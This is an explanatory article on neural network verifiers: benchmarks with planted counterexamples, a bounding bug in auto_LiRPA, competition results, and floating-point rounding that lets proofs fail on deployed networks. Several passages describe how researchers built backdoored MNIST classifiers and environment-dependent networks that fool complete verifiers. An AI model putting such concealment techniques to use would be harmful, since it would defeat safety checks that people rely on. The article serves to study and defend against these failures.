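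Zhou and colleagues tested both devices on four settings of one architecture, with five training runs each, and both proved necessary. When the program stored inputs from only one or ten passes, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. With 300 passes, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 stayed hidden. Without the 0.01 limit, the average was never above 1.2.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attack every box with a much stronger PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. They discard any planted problem for which an attack finds a counterexample. This left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

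The surviving counterexamples are spread unevenly over 26 networks, which cover nine architectures: fully connected and convolutional networks (the usual design for images), transformers, and variants with smooth functions such as Tanh and Sigmoid in place of ReLU. At least seven survived on each of 22 networks. One average-pooling network has none, so it cannot expose a false proof, and another has only one.

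The surviving counterexamples are hard to find because they lie in tiny regions. On an average-pooling network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted points are on average 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ from the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. A cube of that half-width would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the box. A region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling still has practically no chance of hitting it.

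The other ten boxes of each network, 260 in all, have no planted counterexample. Zhou and colleagues call them regular instances and include them so that developers cannot assume every property is violated. No attack found a counterexample in them, but nobody has proved that none exists, so their correct answers are unknown.

### False proofs by tool

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran in two modes, one that splits cases on neurons and one that splits the input box. Marabou ran in the versions that entered the 2023 and 2024 competitions, and PyRAT ran in its default configuration. The following table lists every network on which a tool wrongly reported as proved a property with a planted counterexample. The original results are percentages, converted here into counts.

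| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, neuron splits | α,β-CROWN, input splits | NeuralSAT, neuron splits | NeuralSAT, input splits | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
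| Transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The counts matter because the same percentage can rest on very different amounts of evidence. For α,β-CROWN with neuron splits, both average-pooling rows show "100 per cent", but one is based on a single problem and the other on nine. Over the whole benchmark, this mode gave 10 false proofs on 206 violated properties, and Marabou 2023 gave 29. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave none, but on only 186 violated properties, because neither could read the transformers.

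Rounding is unlikely to explain these errors. Training aims for a gap of 0.01 between the two scores at a planted point, whereas the disputed counterexamples in the 2025 competition missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁶.

The paper's appendix reports that α,β-CROWN with neuron splits repeated its false proofs under five random seeds. However, it gives this result for the average-pooling network, which has no hidden counterexamples in the main results. The appendix may have the wrong label or describe a different training run, so its percentages are less reliable than the main results.

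### One wrong assumption in a shared library

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs on average-pooling networks to auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of the values inside. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves between outputs. The library computed bounds as if the two were always equal, so that windows lie side by side without overlapping. On a network where they differed, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning.

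Such an assumption can lead to a false proof. Suppose the layer has four inputs a, b, c and d, a window of width 2 and a stride of 1. Its outputs are (a + b)/2, (b + c)/2 and (c + d)/2. A program that assumes a stride of 2 takes the second output to be (c + d)/2. If b varies between 0 and 1 while the other inputs stay at 0, the second output ranges over [0, 0.5], but the program computes [0, 0] and will "prove" that the output never exceeds 0.1.

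The developers of auto_LiRPA have since corrected the fault with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers have adopted the correction.

Even so, SoundnessBench could easily have missed the fault. It would have if its only average-pooling network had been the third one, which produced no false proofs on its ten instances with planted counterexamples. The published averages imply that α,β-CROWN with neuron splits found genuine counterexamples for seven of these instances and left three undecided.

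Marabou's developers have not identified the specific error behind its false proofs, but they suspect the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems. That would fit the unsound results on vision transformers in the 2023 competition.

### Clean records from tools that prove little

A verifier that answers "unknown" cannot give a false proof. A record without false proofs is therefore informative only if the tool can prove properties of the same kind of network, and its results on the regular instances give some indication of whether it can.

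On the average-pooling networks, PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none of the regular instances. α,β-CROWN with neuron splits reported proofs for 75 per cent of them, but Zhou and colleagues consider these probably unsound because of the fault. On the Tanh networks and the transformers, only Marabou 2023 reported any proofs. So on all three architectures where the benchmark exposed false proofs, the tools with no known false proofs had not proved anything.

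The same caution applies to the 2024 version of Marabou. The 2023 version falsely "proved" ten properties of a Tanh network. The 2024 version falsely proved none, but it also proved none of the regular instances on Tanh networks. Its developers may have removed the fault, or the fault may remain and the new version may stop before reaching it.

The evidence is better on the remaining six architectures, where α,β-CROWN with neuron splits proved 60 of 180 regular instances. These networks contain 148 planted counterexamples, and no tool gave a false proof on any of them.

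### The planted counterexamples of 2026

Later attacks may find a counterexample that was hidden from current ones. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN with neuron splits found counterexamples for only about 10 of the 206 violated properties. Tools did far better on the 60 instances of the SoundnessBench benchmark in the 2026 competition.

Ladner and colleagues report that five tools each proved 14 properties and that α,β-CROWN submitted accepted counterexamples for 45 others. The benchmark's description doesn't give the number of violated properties, but these results suggest 46. Assuming that number, the last column of the following table shows how many violated properties each tool had no accepted counterexample for. These properties could still test the tool's proofs.

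| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties | Violated properties without an accepted counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 32 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 33 |

In the competition's list of individual runs, a red cross marks a penalty, which can be for a refuted proof or for a missing or invalid counterexample. The nine penalties on this benchmark are therefore not necessarily false proofs. NeuralSAT received eight of them, probably almost all on violated properties, since its accepted proofs seem to account for all the properties that hold. But that doesn't show which kind of error it made.

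When a tool finds a counterexample, its answer is correct, but that property hasn't tested its proof code. The absence of false proofs is therefore more informative for CORA than for Vibecheck, although Vibecheck won the benchmark. CORA found no counterexamples, so it could have produced a false proof for any of the 46 violated properties, and its 14 accepted proofs show that it can prove properties of these networks. n2v also produced no false proofs, but it didn't prove any properties.

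The competition used two new networks, so it does not show that the original 206 counterexamples have become easy to find. The new networks are built from ReLU and other standard operations, with about 1.7 million parameters and 12,000 inputs, while the originals have between 10 and 75 inputs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and competed on it, which might have given the team an advantage. But Vibecheck, which comes from another university, found 39 counterexamples, so inside knowledge cannot explain most of the improvement.

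Zhou and colleagues expected their hidden counterexamples to become easier to find as attacks improve. They recommend testing the benchmark against each new attack and, if the attack finds the counterexamples, using that attack instead of PGD to train new networks. The training method may therefore be useful for longer than any particular set of networks. A team can also use the method to create networks that no other developer has seen and test its own verifier on them, for instance after adding support for a new type of layer.

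### Logical formulas as networks

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, is built from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, who proposed it, generated 100 at random, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and encoded each as a network. The correct answer is therefore known for all 100 instances, including those where the property holds.

Each formula is a list of clauses that must all be true at once, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The encoding represents false as 0 and true as 1. Its network has one input per variable, a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two outputs, y₁ and y₂.

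One neuron per clause is enough to detect a false clause. Take the clause "a or not b or c". It is false only if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and for inputs of 0 or 1 the expression ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. Adding up these neurons gives the number of false clauses, and

y₁ = 1 − (number of false clauses)

reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

However, the verifier works with continuous inputs between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to ½ would make all the clause neurons zero, even for an unsatisfiable formula. The second output rules this out. For each variable x, the expression

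ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. Summing it over all variables gives y₂, so y₂ ≤ 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With v variables and c clauses, this construction needs c + 2v hidden neurons, which matches the size that Ladner and colleagues give. The formulas have up to 100 variables, with between one and five clauses per variable.

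Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and α,β-CROWN answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT, ACT, NNV and n2v also found all 50 counterexamples, but of the 50 properties that hold, PyRAT proved 39, ACT proved one, and NNV and n2v proved none.

Two tools that otherwise did well received penalties. CORA proved all 50 of the properties that hold, so its single penalty must have come from a satisfiable formula. SuperSimple's 14 penalties could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples. An attack that moves in small steps may produce an invalid counterexample by stopping just short of 0 or 1. If each of 100 inputs is off by 10⁻⁵, the construction above gives y₂ = 10⁻³, which is ten times the competition's tolerance.

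SAT ReLU is a weaker test for false proofs than SoundnessBench, because eight tools found all 50 counterexamples and so never had to attempt a proof on a violated property. Its networks also all have the same simple structure, so it could not have exposed the fault in average pooling. It is more useful for measuring how many true properties a tool fails to prove, using its 50 unsatisfiable formulas.

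### From a wrong answer to its cause

From a false proof on a large network, developers can tell that something is wrong but not where. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses delta debugging, a technique from ordinary software in which a program repeatedly removes parts of a failing input while the failure persists. Here the failing input is a network and its property. Ideally, the result would resemble the function g from the first section, which has only two neurons and exposes the faulty subtraction rule in one line of arithmetic.

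After each reduction, the procedure must check whether the verifier is still wrong. A planted counterexample isn't enough for this check, because the smaller network may classify the planted point correctly. *DelBugV* uses a second verifier instead. It starts from a case where the two disagree, replays the counterexample that one of them supplied to find out which is faulty, and uses the other as the reference.

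The reference may also be faulty. An invalid counterexample discredits the verifier that produced it, but it doesn't prove that the other verifier's UNSAT was correct. Two verifiers with the same fault will not disagree, so if α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave the same false proof in the average-pooling error, *DelBugV* could not have started from that error with those two as its pair. The method also needs someone to find a failing case first, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

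ACT, the framework that in 2026 reported all 200 vision transformer instances as verified, checks the computed bounds for faults. Its developers told Ladner and colleagues that it runs the network on sampled inputs and looks for values outside those bounds.

This check can reveal an error without finding a counterexample to the property. The faulty subtraction rule gave the range [0, 0] for g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0.2 the function equals −0.6, which satisfies the property g(x) ≤ 0.5 but lies outside the range. Every input except x = 0.5 gives a value outside this range, although only a quarter of the inputs violate the property. In the average-pooling example, any sample with b above 0 would also fall outside the computed range.

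The check misses faults that leave the bounds correct. If a bug makes the verifier skip one of the cases created by branch and bound, the bounds for the remaining cases may all be right, in which case no sample will violate them. Rounding errors can also make a bound slightly too tight near one corner of the input box, and sampling is unlikely to reveal this.

Despite this check, ACT drew seven penalties on the benchmark of shifted digits. Other tools found counterexamples for eight instances and ACT for only one, so the penalties most likely fell on the violated instances it had missed. The check failed if ACT was penalized for false proofs, but penalties for invalid counterexamples would not show whether the check works. ACT did not enter the competition's version of SoundnessBench, which contained no transformers. The original SoundnessBench includes two transformers, with 20 planted counterexamples,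 that could be used to test ACT's results on that architecture.

### Deliberate faults that go unnoticed

A planted counterexample can reveal a fault in a verifier, but a verifier that passes the test may still have faults. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to measure how large a fault must be for their benchmark to detect it. They ran both verifiers in input-splitting mode on four convolutional networks with 36 planted counterexamples in total.

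One experiment made the input box and the ranges inside the network too small by a fixed fraction. No false proof appeared until that fraction reached 0.26 to 0.50, depending on the network and the tool. The other experiment made the verifier discard a random share of the new cases at every round of branch and bound. No false proof appeared until that share reached 0.38 to 0.45, so a verifier that ignored a third of its new cases would have passed on all four networks.

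Zhou and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the benchmark works, since it reveals both faults once they are large enough. The figures also show that it can miss smaller faults. Every coordinate of a planted point lies at least 98 per cent of the way to the edge of the box, so shrinking the box by more than 2 per cent leaves the counterexample outside. Yet the broken verifiers gave no false proof until the fraction reached 0.26, presumably because their bounds were still too loose to prove anything. The networks are hard to verify, so a faulty tool can go undetected.

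The number of tests also limits what they can show. No tool gave a false proof on the 148 planted counterexamples outside the average-pooling, Tanh and transformer networks. But a verifier with a 2 per cent chance of giving a false proof on each such problem, independently of the others, would still have about one chance in twenty of passing all 148. Faults are rarely independent in this way. The average-pooling error affected only one type of layer, so 186 problems without that layer would not have revealed it.

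## Rounding error and the gap between the verified and the deployed network

The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench violate their properties by far more than ordinary rounding error, so a verifier can pass the benchmark and still handle rounding badly. Rounding can lead to a false proof in two ways. The earlier sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition, illustrates both.

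Suppose the property requires an output below 0.5. The deployed network adds the terms in an order that gives 1, but the verifier's arithmetic gives 0. The verifier then "proves" the property, even though both the real-arithmetic network and the deployed network violate it.

Now suppose the property requires an output above 0.5. The verifier correctly computes 1 for the real-arithmetic network and proves the property, but the deployed network returns 0 and violates it.

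### Rounding inside the verifier

MIPVerify, a complete verifier from 2019, turns the search for a counterexample into a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It passes these to a solver, a general-purpose optimisation program, and reports that the property holds if the solver concludes that no solution exists. Solvers simplify and reorder the equations by their own rules, which commercial vendors usually keep secret, so MIPVerify has little control over how the sums are rounded.

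Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding error with a small network in which very large numbers cancel and leave a small one that decides the label. The small number survived when the network ran, but the solvers used for verification rounded it away. The team tested 8,500 variants with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. Every variant had a counterexample, but all three solvers reported for every variant that none existed.

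The team then built the same mechanism into a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The mechanism acted as a backdoor, making the network give wrong labels when an image contained a chosen pattern. The pattern was faint enough to add to any test image within the allowed disturbance of 0.1 per pixel, so none of the test images was robust. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38 per cent were not robust, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

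Zombori and colleagues also tried four other verifiers without tuning them, and call the results preliminary. Neurify declared safe all 1,000 images it processed, although infinite and undefined values among its bounds suggest an ordinary bug. The verifier nnenum wrongly declared 180 of 980 images safe and left the other 800 undecided. ReluVal could not read the backdoored network, but it found the counterexamples in the small one.

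RefinePoly wrongly declared 33 of 980 images safe. It combines a solver with DeepPoly, a method whose developers claim that its bounds allow for floating-point rounding. Those bounds did not prevent these errors when a solver did part of the verification.

PGD, an ordinary attack that uses the stepwise search described in the previous section, did better than these proofs and found the backdoor on more than 30 per cent of the images. However, a more complicated trigger pattern hid the backdoor from both PGD and a second attack.

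Zombori and colleagues defend against the attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left the accuracy at 98.11 per cent but disrupted the exact cancellation the backdoor depended on. The backdoor stopped working in about half of the changed networks. In one where it still worked, MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3 per cent of the test images. The team offers this only as a defence against its own attack and expects that others are possible.

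Verifiers that don't use a solver can make similar errors. Some compute a certified radius and guarantee that no disturbance within it will change the label. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found misclassified inputs inside such radii. Rounding had made the computed radii larger than the true ones. They recommend calculating the radius with interval arithmetic.

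This kind of error has well-known remedies. PyRAT rounds its intervals outwards, and a certifier by Tobler and colleagues computes with exact fractions. Many leading tools do neither. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. MIPVerify did not enter the 2026 competition, but several entrants still call Gurobi.

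### Inputs that refute a robustness claim

Zombori and colleagues had to alter a network to make the verifier produce a wrong result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) left the network unchanged and searched for inputs on which MIPVerify's results were false. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each network, they took 32 images on which MIPVerify had verified it as robust.

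1. Darken the image little by little until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed disturbance that brings the network closest to changing its label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that disturbed image, staying within the allowed limits, until the running network gives a different label.

The third step works because rounding errors vary irregularly when the input changes slightly. If the correct class's score leads by less than this variation, some nearby input is likely to give another class a higher score.

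Jia and Rinard ran each network using five methods available in PyTorch for computing its convolutional layers. The table shows the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a refuting input.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
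| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. The weights were the same in every row, so the search's success rate depended on software settings that MIPVerify did not take into account.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so their 82 successes in 320 attempts do not mean that a quarter of its proofs were false. They did not refute its claims about the original, undarkened images. The experiment also does not show whether the network's rounding or Gurobi's caused the failures, since some of the refuted claims may have been false even for the real-arithmetic network.

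CROWN, an incomplete verifier and the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, was harder to exploit. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so it can prove a property only when the network satisfies it by a margin, and here that margin was larger than the rounding error. Branch and bound can remove this protection because it tightens the bounds until they barely meet the threshold. Jia and Rinard did exploit CROWN with a network they built for the purpose, and found refuting inputs under all five methods.

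Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must bound the rounding error in the network's computation as well as in its own. They reject the remedy of proving robustness for disturbances up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the margin, and someone who controls the weights can make the error larger. According to Murray, a few tools bound both errors, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and FMIPVerify, a successor to MIPVerify's approach. These tools can handle only smaller networks or prove less.

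### Theoretical and practical soundness

By 2021, researchers knew that a proof about the real-arithmetic network might not hold for the deployed one. In 2025, Szász and colleagues made this distinction precise and asked whether the most careful methods of the time could close the gap.

Let f(x) be the output of the real-arithmetic network and let X be the set of allowed inputs. The verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u. It is theoretically sound if

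l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in X,

even though the verifier itself computes with floating-point numbers.

An environment is the combination of hardware, software and number format that runs the network. Let fₑ(x) be the output in environment e. The verifier is practically sound if

l ≤ fₑ(x) ≤ u for every x in X and every environment e in which the network may run.

If the order of additions varies from run to run, one machine may produce several values of fₑ(x) for the same input, and the bounds must contain all of them.

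MIPVerify failed the first condition on the networks of Zombori and colleagues. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding and several of its refinements meet that condition, but Szász and colleagues prove that these methods can fail the second.

### Interval bounds and the order of a sum

Interval arithmetic adds two ranges by the rule

[a, b] + [c, d] = [down(a + c), up(b + d)],

where "down" and "up" round to the nearest representable number in that direction. Let T be an order of operations, such as "add the first two numbers, then the third". Write f_T(x) for the network's floating-point output in that order and I_T(X) for the interval that the verifier computes in the same order and number format. The positive result is that

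f_T(x) ∈ I_T(X) for every x in X.

To see why, suppose the network adds p and q, and the verifier's intervals [a, b] and [c, d] contain them. Then p + q lies between a + c and b + d. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded sum lies between down(a + c) and up(b + d), which are the endpoints of the verifier's new interval. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

The argument holds only if the verifier and the network perform the same additions. If the network adds in a different order S, its output f_S(x) may lie outside I_T(X). Szász's (2025) slides, *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example with three numbers, 2⁵³, 1 and 1, whose true sum is 2⁵³ + 2.

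| Order of addition | Floating-point result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

In the first row, rounding removes each 1 separately. In the second, the two ones add up to 2, which is large enough to remain after rounding. Each interval contains its own row's result, but the second interval does not contain the first row's result.

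Suppose a network subtracts 2⁵³ from the sum and the property requires an output of at least 1. A verifier that uses the second order computes the interval [2, 2] and proves the property. A deployed network that uses the first order outputs 0. The proof holds for the real-arithmetic network, which outputs 2, but not for the deployed one. A verifier that used exact fractions would also compute 2 and produce the same false proof about the deployed network.

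A verifier that used the first order would compute [0, 4] and return "unknown". It would use no information about the deployed network and would avoid the false proof only because its interval happened to be wide enough.

Checking every order of addition is not feasible. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, even if a + b and b + a count as the same, and a single neuron may add hundreds or thousands of numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness therefore takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

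### Networks that behave differently on different machines

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the environment. With one number format or order of addition, it labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly. With another, it labelled only 0.11 per cent correctly, far below the about 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

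They made one version of the network that reacts to numerical precision and others that react to the order of operations, some harder for a verifier to handle than others. They ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. All ten missed the altered behaviour of the precision-dependent network and the hardest order-dependent network, but all handled the easiest order-dependent network correctly.

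Each altered network contains a small calculation whose exact result is always the same but whose rounded result depends on the computing environment. The rest of the network responds to the rounded result. The verifier's bounds for the calculation include the exact value, and perhaps the value rounded in the verifier's own order of operations, but not the value that the deployed network computes. The verifier therefore analyses only the normal behaviour. Splitting the inputs into smaller cases does not help, because the machine triggers the change, not the input.

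For the same reason, an attack like PGD would not find the altered behaviour if run in an environment where the network behaves normally. By contrast, an attack on the running network could find the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues.

All ten configurations failed on the hardest network, so their success on the easiest one is weak evidence that they are safe. A verifier may also cover the deployed network's result by luck, as the interval [0, 4] shows.

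Szász and colleagues ran the hardest network in eight environments, and the altered behaviour never appeared. A claim that this network is robust may therefore have been true on every machine they tried. It would be false only on a machine that adds in a particular order, which is possible in principle. The precision-dependent network is the stronger practical warning, since developers often train or check a network in one number format and deploy it in another.

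### A fault in the verifier or a limit of its promise

No one disputes that MIPVerify was at fault when it missed the backdoor built by Zombori and colleagues, because its verdict was false for the real-arithmetic network it was supposed to analyse. People disagree about whether a verifier is also at fault when its proof holds for the real-arithmetic network but not for the deployed one.

Szász and colleagues hold that the purpose of verification is to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. They write that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails by that standard. Zombori and colleagues had similarly argued that verification should apply to the network "as it is computed in practice".

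One defense of the verifiers is that their developers aren't told how the network will be computed. A network file typically lists layers and weights but not the order in which a machine will add the products. The developers therefore define robustness and prove theorems for a mathematical function. On this view, the error lies with whoever applies those theorems to a machine that computes something else.

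This defence is reasonable for a research paper that states its assumption, but weaker for a tool that reports only "robust". Jia and Rinard note that research on verifiers rarely discusses floating-point soundness, and suggest that tools which account for rounding should state which implementations their results cover. If a verdict named the number format and the permitted orders of addition, users could check whether their machine met those conditions. If it did, a false proof would clearly be due to an error in the verifier.

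The two sides also disagree about which tools are floating-point sound. Szász concludes in a slide deck that no existing neural network verifier is, whereas Murray says DeepZ, DeepPoly and several others are. Much of the disagreement comes from their different criteria. Murray asks whether a tool accounts for the network's rounding under standard floating-point rules, while Szász and colleagues ask whether its bounds hold in whatever environment the network finally runs in, which may use a different precision than the verifier assumed.

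An unknown order of addition is not an insurmountable obstacle. Murray uses a classical bound on the rounding error of a sum of n products, which holds for any order:

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products),

apart from a tiny extra term for results close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 1, the bound is slightly more than 3. The true sum is 2⁵³ + 2 and the worst result in the table is 2⁵³, an error of 2, so the bound covers it. The price is a wider range and therefore fewer proofs. The bound also assumes that the machine rounds each operation in the standard way. Murray's theory does not yet cover fused operations, which combine several steps into one, or some of the specialised code that runs on particular hardware.

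The risk from an uncovered environment depends on who controls the deployment. Zombori and colleagues describe a supplier who submits a network for approval and then runs it. If the approval covers only the structure and weights, the supplier could choose an order of addition that activates the hidden behaviour. An operator who runs an untrusted supplier's network on the operator's own fixed hardware faces a smaller risk, and can reduce it by testing the network in the deployment environment.

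### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Murray tested whether rounding produces false proofs for ordinary networks. The experiments used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. The certifier declares an input robust to disturbances of size up to ε if the lead exceeds L × ε. Because it computes with exact fractions, it makes no rounding errors of its own, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

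Murray first looked for any false certificate, using networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search found 30 for each network, but only for disturbances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard disturbance sizes for these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

The next search used ordinary test images and the standard sizes. For each image certified as robust, PGD searched within the allowed distance for an image that the running network would label differently. It found none for any of the three networks. The search can miss counterexamples, so this doesn't prove that every certificate is true, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters for networks and images like these.

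The result changed when Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger while leaving the real-arithmetic network almost unchanged. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still classed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 204 (2.5 per cent) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9 per cent) on CIFAR-10, and it may have missed others.

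The error bound for sums explains the contrast. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, so for a sum of 1,000 products the rounding error is at most about 0.00006 times the sum of their absolute values. In an ordinary network those values are moderate, and the error is small compared with the winning class's lead on most images. An altered network can contain enormous values that cancel almost completely. The rounding error grows with the size of those values, so it can exceed the small difference left after they cancel, which determines the lead.

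Murray's reassuring result does not extend to every verifier. The certifier overestimates how quickly the lead can shrink, so the properties it certifies usually hold with some margin. A complete verifier can prove a property that holds only by a tiny margin, and Jia and Rinard refuted proofs of this kind without altering any weights. In the 2025 competition, the counterexamples that held on one machine but not on another were similarly close to the threshold. For an untampered network, checking the size of the margin is therefore a useful precaution, even after the property has been proved.

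Lower precision makes that margin more important. Murray ran the same unaltered networks in half precision, which keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of the 24 in single precision. The first search then found false certificates for disturbances between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. The largest was about a sixteenth of the standard disturbance size for CIFAR-10, whereas in single precision every false certificate was for a disturbance at least 70,000 times smaller than that standard.

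## Verifiers that model the arithmetic the network runs on

To prove a property of the deployed network, a verifier must model the arithmetic the network performs. The verifier can reproduce that arithmetic exactly, or it can reason in real numbers and allow for the largest error rounding could cause. Engineers can also make this easier by restricting how the deployed network may compute.

### Verifying the network as a program

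Some verifiers for ordinary C code model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. To use one on a neural network, an engineer converts the network into C, which fixes the number format and the order of every addition.

SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), shows the kind of error these verifiers can catch. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but at the slightly larger input 15.00000286 the result is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to that input gives 16.00000286, which single precision cannot store. The machine rounds it up to 16.00000381, and the larger denominator lowers the result. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would wrongly conclude that the deployed function never decreases.

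The current version of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 problems ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 problems and is violated in the other 462. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per problem.

| Tool | Correct proofs | Violations correctly reported | False proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
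|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC solved 371 problems correctly, ESBMC 162 and Pinaka 115. Across all eight tools, 86 per cent of runs ended without an answer. The rest produced 1,018 verdicts, of which 225 were wrong. That is 22 per cent of the verdicts and 3 per cent of all runs.

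Almost all the errors were false alarms. Only PeSCo gave false proofs. All ten were for networks built from logical formulas, and PeSCo got no correct results on that family. The clean records of 2LS and DIVINE are weak evidence of reliability, since the two tools together proved only 18 properties.

Some of the correct reports of violations may be luck, because Edoardo Manino and his colleagues compared each verdict with the expected answer but did not check the counterexamples. On basic mathematical functions, CBMC was right 22 times and wrong 33 times, which is no better than guessing.

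The expected answers also vary in how well they are supported. For the simplest functions, the team tried every possible single-precision input. Other answers follow from how the team built the problems. The remaining 331 problems come from VNN-COMP. For the 125 of these whose property supposedly holds, the team had to rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic. For those whose property is violated, it replayed the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped 2 of 208 problems because none of their counterexamples still violated the property.

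### Missing mathematical functions

Many networks call functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent from C's math library, math.h. The floating-point arithmetic standard recommends that these functions return the correctly rounded result, but common compilers supply different approximations. A software verifier usually has only the function's name to work with, so it may stop without a result or assume something about what the function returns.

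In NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 180 problems call these functions. The team reran them with the source code of a real library, MUSL, added to each problem. CBMC's definite verdicts fell from 169 to 57, and nearly all its false alarms on these problems disappeared, while its correct answers hardly changed. CBMC had probably allowed the functions to return values that a real library never produces. Missing definitions do not explain all of CBMC's 121 false alarms, because 24 of them were on the networks built from logical formulas, which use only ReLU.

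The same change made two other tools worse. CPAChecker went from no definite verdicts on these problems to 27, and PeSCo from 3 to 37, but most of the verdicts were wrong. The expected answers assume correctly rounded functions, which MUSL does not always provide. A few of those answers could therefore be wrong for a program that uses MUSL.

### The limit on size

Modelling every operation exactly takes a lot of computation. Of the 331 problems from VNN-COMP, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none, even though these networks have at most 256 neurons in a layer. In another family of 108 problems, ESBMC solved 16. When the layers had more than four neurons, it found some violations but did not prove any properties.

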